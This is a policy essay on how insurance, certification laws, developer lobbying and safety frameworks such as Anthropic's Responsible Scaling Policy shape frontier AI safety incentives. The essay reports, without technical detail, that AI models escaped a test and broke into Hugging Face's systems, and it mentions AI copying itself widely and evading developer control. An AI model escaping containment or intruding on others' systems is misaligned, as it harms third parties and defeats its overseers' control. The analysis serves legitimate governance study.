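The largest developers can't buy enough insurance even for ordinary lawsuits. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Insurers may become even more cautious. Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* describes the warnings Anthropic gave investors in 2026 as it prepared to go public.

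A large developer without insurance bears all of any loss it can afford, so it avoids the moral hazard of taking less care because an insurer would pay. But it also has no insurer to inspect its work or correct it when it underestimates its risks.

New insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI, mostly to smaller companies. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give an example of how such cover can encourage safety. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot AI tools, and within months OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises. Smaller companies could not credibly promise as much, so some bought insurance to win customers, and to get it they had to adopt the safeguards the insurer wanted. Frontier developers are under less pressure to adopt such safeguards because they can back the promise with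 their own money.

### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in September 2026 that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for research they could all use.

All three authors have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist and Dattani founded and where Trout is a research fellow. The start-up writes safety standards, audits AI products and helps insurers price AI risks, so it could gain a great deal if governments encouraged or required AI insurance. Trout's 2025 paper states that the company did not fund the research. These ties are a reason to look harder at the three authors' optimistic arguments, though they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

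The 2025 paper gives the fullest design for compulsory cover:

- Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy it.
- It would cover only specific catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, which insurers normally exclude.
- Each policy would pay at least about $2 billion.
- A developer could not meet the requirement through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives, but a subsidiary is unlikely to stand up to its owner.

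Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such policies. They told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit each year, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects the supply to run out above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly at a higher price if the developers refused.

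Under this plan a statute would require the insurance, and the insurance would give developers a financial reason to take precautions that no statute mentions. If five members shared losses equally, a $2 billion disaster at one would cost each $400 million, so every member would want the others to be careful, as American nuclear operators do. But the company at fault would pay only a fifth of the loss, so the mutual would have to discourage carelessness by raising that company's premium or threatening to withdraw its cover.

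A mutual might find this difficult. Like the FINRA-style body that Thomas proposes, it would be run by competitors who have secrets to keep from one another. Trout suggests that no single member would control the board. The members could still all agree to be lenient with themselves, which is one reason the paper also proposes requiring the insurer to have a high financial rating. Rating agencies would have reason to object if the insurer charged too little for the risk.

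The mutual would also bear only a small part of the largest risks. In the $5 trillion example, a $2 billion policy gives the insurer an expected loss of $20 million a year, compared with $50 billion for society as a whole. Trout's best answer is that many precautions against a $2 billion disaster would also prevent a much larger one. This is probably true of better monitoring and containment, but less likely to be true of a precaution that matters only in the worst cases, such as a plan for regaining control of an AI that has copied itself widely.

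More money could come from catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive yearly interest, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and estimates that investors would want interest of 10% to 14% because the risk is uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million, which is less than a single policy under Trout's plan. AI Frontiers thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, and that safer developers would pay less.

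However, it would be hard to define the disaster that triggers payment. If payment depended on a court ruling, victims might wait years. A faster trigger, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, might release the money when nobody had been hurt. A serious AI accident would probably also lower the value of technology shares, so investors would lose money on their shares and on the payout at the same time.

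For anything much larger, the government would have to pay. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the worst disasters. Free reinsurance would add to moral hazard, so Trout would have the government charge developers according to the risk they create.

No one has good data for setting that charge. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the government make insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it has long done for terrorist attacks. Past disasters suggest this could help. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while many business-interruption insurers had not considered a pandemic and suffered heavy losses. The estimates would still be rough, and if the government set its charge too low,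 it would subsidise the developers most likely to cause a disaster.

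## Laws that developers ask for

A developer that worries about lawsuits can buy insurance or ask legislators to change the law. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting state laws on AI, but in 2026 it asked for stricter rules in California and mandatory rules for the whole country. Anthropic drafted a federal bill the same year.

Supporting a law is much easier than obeying it when it conflicts with a developer's interests. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer's endorsement would raise the bill's chance of passing from 10% to 12%. The endorsement then costs the developer $2 million on average, which might be a fair price for the good publicity. Obeying the law is a separate decision that comes up each time such a conflict arises, and it depends on the chance of getting caught and the consequences. A company can cut corners under a law it campaigned for, or comply with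 one it opposed. OpenAI resisted California's SB 53 in 2025, but in May 2026 it published a framework explaining how its practices fit the law.

### What a developer can gain from a law

Some laws protect a developer in court if it has followed an approved standard. Laws can also help its business.

Complying with one law is cheaper than complying with several. California, New York and Illinois all require safety frameworks and incident reports, so a developer has to follow three statutes and any changes to them. A federal law could leave developers with one set of rules by overriding the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. If Congress copied the strictest state's rules, developers would save only paperwork. Weaker federal rules would also free them from some of their current duties, which the states could not restore.

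A law can also impose the same costs on rivals. Suppose a developer would lose $300 million in sales if it alone spent an extra month testing a model, but only $50 million if every developer had to wait. A law requiring the tests would save $250 million for a developer that would have run them anyway, and cost $50 million for one that would have skipped them. So equal treatment mainly gives companies a reason to support a law if they already expect to take the precaution. Anthropic made this argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, warning that competition might otherwise push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

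Small companies suffer most from rules with a fixed cost. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. SB 53 reduces this problem because its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

Finally, a law can reassure customers. Banks and hospitals may hesitate to use AI agents after a series of break-ins, and an official check could persuade them, as federal inspection persuaded foreign buyers of American pork. Safety campaigners might support such a law for their own reasons, as in Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists.

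### What certification is worth in court

California and Connecticut have passed laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to certify that a developer meets safety standards. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had proposed a market of this kind, in which governments license private regulators and developers must pay them for oversight. A nonprofit called Fathom turned a related proposal into model legislation and sponsored California's bill, SB 813.

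An earlier version of SB 813 contained a safe harbour, which would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met an approved private body's standards, according to Weil (2026) in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The legislature passed the bill without the shield, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, although Weil, a law professor writing in July, thought it had failed.

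Under the enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), certification will work roughly like this:

1. By 1 January 2028, a state agency publishes its criteria for approving certifiers, including technical expertise and independence.
2. An auditor applies for approval and describes the tests and methods it would use.
3. A developer may hire an approved certifier at the market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.
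4. The certifier reports to the state each year on its methods and any changes in its funding. It may black out trade secrets.
5. The agency can suspend or remove a certifier, for example for conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

Developers don't have to take part. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That adds little to existing law. In an American negligence case, a company can usually present evidence that it followed a recognised standard, and the jury can still decide that it should have done more. An audit could also help the victim if it found a weakness that the developer then ignored.

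The audits that the California law defines are also limited. They examine whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. The chemical industry's outside certifiers made similar checks for Responsible Care, with no visible effect on pollution.

Connecticut's legislature first put its version in a broad AI bill, then replaced it with a similar one in a consumer-protection act, according to OLR (2026), the legislature's research office. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state approve up to five certifiers for a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Each certifier must describe the harms it aims to prevent, define an acceptable level of risk and propose ways to measure whether certified models stay within it. These requirements come closer to testing safety itself than California's audits of internal controls do.

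In Connecticut, a certificate counts as evidence only when a private party sues over an injury or damaged property. It must also cover the type of harm involved, so a certificate for resistance to cyberattacks would not help a developer whose chatbot had harmed a teenager. A developer cannot use its certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the certifier or failed to make a correction the certifier required.

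The university institute evaluating the pilot must report by the end of January 2029, 16 months after the pilot starts. Few lawsuits are likely to reach a verdict by then, so the report will probably come too early to show whether certificates affect the outcome.

Even weak protection could change a developer's decisions. In the earlier example, a developer expected to pay about 9% of victims' losses, just enough to make a stricter check on users worthwhile. Suppose a certificate lowers a suing victim's chance of winning from 30% to 24%. The developer then expects to pay 7.4% of the losses (0.5 × 0.24 × 0.62), below the roughly 8% needed to justify the check. It would drop the check unless the certifier required it. A full safe harbour would have a much larger effect, so the quality of the standard would matter even more.

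### The benefits of signing the EU's code

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps a developer more in dealing with its regulator than in dealing with people harmed by its AI. The code, published in July 2025, turns the AI Act's broad duties into specific commitments on transparency and copyright, and on safety and security for the most capable models.

Under the Act, a developer can rely on the code to show that it complies. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show this another way, and the European Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $900 million for a developer with a turnover of $30 billion. Reducing that fine by one hundredth would save the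 developer $9 million, nine times California's maximum fine for a violation.

Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, and it gives no immunity from private lawsuits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed anyway. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

OpenAI had signed the European code when it wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2025. It proposed that California treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed that code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

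| | Private lawsuits | Cases brought by the government |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case | The same, if the state sues over harm |
| Connecticut's pilot | A certificate is evidence in some injury and property cases | The developer can't use the certificate |
| The EU's code | No immunity | An easier way to show compliance, and perhaps a lower fine |

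### Who chooses the certifier?

In both states, developers can choose their certifiers and pay them. Weil compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop for a generous rating. California's ban on fees that depend on the result prevents a developer from simply buying a pass, but a certifier that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

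Letting developers choose their certifier causes trouble even if every certifier is honest. Suppose Connecticut approves five certifiers, and each rejects a dangerous model 80% of the time. A developer that can try all five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass. This assumes that the certifiers make independent mistakes and don't know about earlier rejections. A public list of rejections would help a lot. Connecticut requires participation to be transparent to the public, but it is unclear whether that covers failed applications.

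Supporters of the system argue that the state can remove lenient certifiers. Connecticut, for instance, can do so if a certified model causes the harm the certifier was supposed to prevent and the certifier's methods were seriously deficient. Weil replies that the state would need expertise it lacks, which is also the weakness of the agency in Thomas's plan.

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers check them, because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay the claims. His model is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, since they lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. With frontier AI, the people who might be hurt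 are often not the buyers. He would keep public oversight for disasters too large to insure.

Another remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and those factories polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so rechecking an AI evaluation would be harder. But random assignment and central payment would still remove an evaluator's reason to please the company.

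### OpenAI's change of position

In 2025 OpenAI argued that separate state laws would cause confusion and cost too much to follow. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, suggested support for a federal moratorium on state AI rules in a post. Greg Brockman, its president, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political group that opposed such laws, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026).

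California passed SB 53 without the yearly outside audits that an earlier draft had required, according to *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry.

OpenAI's position changed after its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, since SB 53's reporting rules did not cover it. In August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

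The requested law would fill a gap, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct by a model that could both bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that shut down a hospital's website without exposing any data might not count. OpenAI was also already paying to expand its own monitoring, and the law would have made its rivals pay for something similar.

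In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports, monitoring for misaligned behaviour and alignment tests that developers must run before release. It also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, biological threats and children's use of chatbots. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states build a shared standard that Congress can later adopt.

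A compulsory alignment test could be expensive for OpenAI. Less than three weeks after making the proposal, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI had chosen the pass mark itself, and a legal requirement would constrain it much more if someone else chose the mark.

OpenAI also helped shape Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September. It is named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. The law requires chatbot companies to provide crisis support, age verification and parental controls. It also limits advertising aimed at children. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including content about self-harm and emotional manipulation.

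The negotiations were sometimes heated, though Forlini's sources did not say which points caused the most trouble. OpenAI told legislators that ChatGPT differs from social media and that most teenagers use it for specific projects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't allow users under 18.

Much of Adam's Law matches what OpenAI was already doing, since ChatGPT already had parental controls and age estimates. The liability clause matters more, because OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over suicides when the law passed. But a duty to take "reasonable measures" resembles ordinary negligence law, so the clause may add less than it seems to.

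### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic supported SB 53 while OpenAI resisted it, though Anthropic said it would prefer a federal law. In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework calling for compulsory outside evaluation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which can kill large numbers of people, and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards.

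In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the injuries would have to be serious and that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

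California's SB 53 uses the same figures to help define the catastrophes that a developer's safety framework must address, so the developer has to think about such dangers long before they are imminent. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to limit when the government can act. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and would almost certainly have fallen below the draft's threshold.

Anthropic said that the draft represents the proposals in its June framework. On several points, however, it is weaker than what the company and Amodei had called for:

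| | June framework and Amodei's essay | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate a model | Evaluators who meet published standards, perhaps with a licence | Evaluators who register with the government but certify themselves |
| Who pays them | Possibly the government or a shared fund | The developer may, if the payment doesn't depend on the result |
| When the government can stop a model | When it fails high safety standards | When a federal court finds an imminent risk above the threshold |

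Safety advocates strongly criticised the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require licensed evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The court would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

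Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave child-safety laws in place. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to restrict a dangerous model than it is now. If he is right, the law could in that respect make AI less safe than having no such law, even if developers fully complied.

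Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It has good provisions on companies' security and covers containment failures and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Telling the motives apart

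Both companies present their proposals as responses to real danger, and the incidents of 2026 make that believable. Stanciuc is more sceptical of OpenAI, observing that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. They may want rules that the leading developers already meet, which would require little of those developers and burden their rivals. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears government action against itself more than a government too weak to control the industry.

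Anthropic has some reason for that fear after the government's June order restricting its models, and requiring the government to go to court would protect the company from arbitrary orders. A company could sincerely want strong safety rules and still distrust the officials who would enforce them. But that distrust doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, since political appointees could be kept out of independent licensing. It also doesn't explain why states should lose their power to suspend a dangerous model, which a wish for a single, predictable national standard explains better.

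General statements of support can't settle the question, because all these motives lead a company to favour some kind of law. Its position on the most expensive clauses is more informative:

| Clause | What the developer would give up | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else sets the pass mark for safety tests | Control over when it can release a model | OpenAI wants mandatory tests; Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set safety standards |
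| States can add stricter rules | The savings from a single standard | OpenAI wants Congress to build on state laws; Anthropic's draft would override many of them |
| The government can stop a model quickly | Possibly months of sales | Anthropic's draft would require a court order |
| Victims can sue a company that met the standard | Protection in court | OpenAI supported Adam's Law and its liability clause |

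The timing of a company's support also matters. OpenAI's policy executive Ann O'Leary praised Adam's Law after the legislature had passed it, when opposition would have achieved little. Knowing what the company asked legislators to remove during the negotiations would reveal more. Private drafts and lobbying records are useful for the same reason. Anthropic's leaked bill revealed much more about the company's priorities than its published framework had.

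Both companies' support for Illinois's SB 315 is the strongest evidence that they are willing to accept burdens. The bill requires yearly outside audits of the kind that California dropped. Auditors can see whatever material they reasonably need, and developers must publish a summary of the findings. But the audits mostly check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company can make them easier to pass by promising less in that framework.

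The evidence is consistent with OpenAI wanting its rivals to meet standards it was already adopting, although the compulsory alignment tests it requested could be expensive. Anthropic's record is harder to interpret, because it supported regulation earlier and then drafted a bill that would restrict the government's power over the company.

According to the Governor of California, the state's proposals of November 2026 could set standards, require outside tests and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Such a limit could slow the research that both companies depend on to stay ahead, so supporting it would be a much greater sacrifice for them than supporting voluntary certification.

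## Whether rules that suit developers last longer

OpenAI opposed state AI laws in 2025 and asked for stricter ones in 2026. A developer's interest in a rule can appear that quickly, and it can presumably disappear as quickly. Even so, there is an argument that interest-backed rules are durable:

1. A rule ends when keeping it costs a developer more than breaking it or getting it repealed.
2. Interest-backed rules reach that point less often than other rules.
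3. So interest-backed rules last longer.

The argument that rules last longer when they suit developers is circular if the only evidence that a rule suits a developer is that the developer has kept it. A fair test has to estimate how much a rule benefits the developer at the start, and then measure how long the rule lasts.

The first premise applies best to rules that a developer writes for itself, because the developer can drop them whenever it likes. Legislators and presidents end laws, often for reasons that have little to do with a developer's costs.

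A company can drop one of its own rules even if the rule hasn't become expensive to follow. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a promise to protect its less capable models from distillation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), these models were not yet dangerous enough to need the promise. A developer has a commercial reason to protect its models anyway, so it could drop the promise and keep blocking distillation. Rules that suit a developer may even be easier to drop, because the developer doesn't need them in writing.

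Whether the second premise holds depends on how much a developer gains from a rule. Suppose a voluntary safeguard costs $10 million a year and brings in $12 million. If its cost rises by a quarter, the developer is better off without it. Now suppose a law also costs $10 million a year to obey and brings the developer nothing, but breaking it would cost $40 million a year in expected penalties. The developer obeys until the cost quadruples. Only the safeguard is interest-backed, but the developer will keep obeying the law through a much larger rise in cost, as long as nobody repeals it.

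A rule can also be supported by both the law and the developer's financial interest. Suppose a law has a 5% chance of repeal each year, and the safeguard it requires has a 10% chance each year of no longer paying for itself. Over five years, the chance of repeal is 23% and the chance that the safeguard stops paying for itself is 41%. If the two are unrelated, the chance of losing both kinds of support is only 9%. They are probably related, though, because a developer that no longer profits from a safeguard has a reason to lobby against the law.

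### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes it possible to compare commitments within one company, where the managers, rivals and politics are the same for all of them. Anthropic published it in September 2023 as the first framework of its kind. It consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The ASL-3 safeguards, for example, include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection for model weights.

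Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready. In version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed that implication and sorted its commitments into those it would keep alone and those it recommended for the whole industry:

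| Earlier commitment | Likely cost to Anthropic | What happened in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards, in use since May 2025 | Moderate | Anthropic promised to keep them whatever its rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | Very high | It became a recommendation to the industry |
| A pause if safeguards are not ready | Possibly the company's place in the race | Anthropic dropped it, except in limited circumstances |
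| A written case that risks are acceptable once AI can do a junior researcher's job | Staff time and perhaps a delay | Anthropic dropped it and recommended a similar case to the industry, at a higher threshold |

Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but might not manage the higher levels without help. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights and considers the highest "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that by the time models were capable enough to need the higher ASL safeguards, governments and rivals would see the danger and act together.

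That hope failed partly because the test results were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

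Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It admits that this had not yet happened, which means Anthropic dropped the pledge in anticipation of the problem. An executive gave TIME a similar reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

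### Was the pledge ever firm?

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. If a company can withdraw a promise once it becomes inconvenient, outsiders have less reason to trust its new promises.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative but their later view was more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because of an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version of the policy, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers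 still thought the pledge to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. They like two additions in version 3.0: regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, and a public list of safety goals.

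They still worry that Anthropic can now publish a report calling the risk unacceptable and then release a model without adequate safeguards, which used to risk a scandal. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Their other concerns are that Anthropic mostly judges its own progress and that it could have promised more with little added burden, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

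The pledge is a poor test of whether such rules last, because its escape clause was so broad that the promise was never entirely firm. Comparing Anthropic's commitments is more useful. The company kept the safeguards it could maintain alone and gave up those that might have made it lose the race, much as an agreement fails when keeping it no longer serves each party's interests.

But a safeguard can be affordable without being profitable. Filters against biological weapons use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, and most of the people they protect are not customers. Anthropic stopped promising stronger security even though it would protect the company's model weights. Cost therefore explains the decisions better than commercial benefit does. Companies may also find it easier to continue a practice than to start one, and the surviving safeguards were already running.

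Anthropic had narrowed even the surviving security standard in May 2025, the month the company first applied it, by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because the risk was small or because the protection was hard to build.

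### Four more revisions and a six-week delay

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 was still current in early December. Some revisions tightened the policy and others loosened it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

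The policy still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research:

- If Anthropic has such a model and no rival is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will hold back until its own safeguards are as good.

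In both situations, waiting would set Anthropic back relatively little. The company doesn't promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when waiting would set it back the most. Since version 3.1, the policy has noted that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't require the company to do so.

One of the policy's most serious thresholds, AI that doubles the pace at which AI itself improves, arrived sooner than many people expected. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry for this threshold include security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Its own plan requires research into stronger security, thorough records of its AI development, and outside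 review, but doesn't promise that level.

A company can do more than its policy requires, at least for a while. On 30 November, nine months after dropping the pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

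Delaying its next model may have served Anthropic's interests. Its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't prove that investors valued caution, because rumours of a major breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread that weekend. Anthropic was also under pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters and a statement by a coalition of safety groups that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

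In the same announcement, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. As in version 3.0, the company accepts a small burden alone and would take on the larger one only under a rule that binds everyone.

Anthropic has also met at least one goal that it was free to miss. In February it set out to become as good at getting past its own filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded in October, almost three months early. Better filters help protect Anthropic from scandal, and the goal did not require delaying any model, so this is an easy case for the argument that rules that suit developers last longer.

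### How other developers changed their frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) checked whether other developers' commitments also weaken over time. Zhu collected every publicly available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Korean company Naver. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions sentence by sentence.

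Zhu treated each statement that committed a developer to a practice as a separate commitment and looked for its counterpart in the next version. A change counted if it affected what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the developer had to disclose, or what followed from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, for example, but rewording a sentence without changing its force did not. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu classed it as weakened.

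Zhu found 306 such changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place. Excluding the changes that went both ways lowers the figure to 70%. Weakening was more common than strengthening in nine of the twelve pairs. The developers also added 173 new commitments, which are not included in the 75%.

The 230 weakened commitments make up about 43% of those in the earlier versions. Developers left roughly as many unchanged and strengthened about 14%. If every revision carried the same risk, a commitment would have about a one-in-three chance of getting through two revisions without being weakened.

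That estimate is probably too pessimistic for minor updates. Zhu left five of Anthropic's revisions out of the main comparison because the company had published marked-up copies that showed every edit. When Zhu traced one of these separately, only 4 of 60 commitments had become weaker.

The study also compared each change with the developer's own changelog or announcement to see whether the developer had disclosed it. A change counted as disclosed only if the developer's account made clear to a reader that this particular commitment had changed and in which direction. xAI published neither a changelog nor an announcement, so these results exclude it. Among the other developers, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were undisclosed.

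This definition includes changes that developers announced only vaguely. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, such as by doubling it. The company deleted the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. When Zhu counted only changes that the developer had not mentioned even in general terms, the gap almost disappeared, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. So developers were vaguer about weakenings but hardly more likely to omit them entirely.

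Claude, an AI model, did much of the classification, and Zhu then reviewed many of the results. No other person independently repeated the work. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 items and put the share of weakenings at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in Zhu's codes for the same items. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the finding that weakening was more common than strengthening seems reliable.

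### Which commitments weakened?

If rules that suit developers last longer, commitments against a developer's interest should weaken most. Zhu sorts commitments into nine categories, including security, governance and outside involvement. Governance had the most changes, at 86, compared with 34 for security and 20 for outside involvement. But these totals combine weakenings, strengthenings and additions, so they don't show which category weakened most. Security may also have had fewer changes than governance because the frameworks contained fewer security commitments.

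Zhu's individual examples give a mixed picture:

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later version | What keeping it might have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a model that tests rate as high-risk | It may release the model if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Sales or users |
| Anthropic | To delete a model's weights as a last resort | No such promise | One of its main assets |
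| OpenAI | To keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments | It may use outside evaluators at its discretion | Secrets and time |
| Microsoft | To discuss improving the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Very little |
| Anthropic | To keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | No such promise | Very little |

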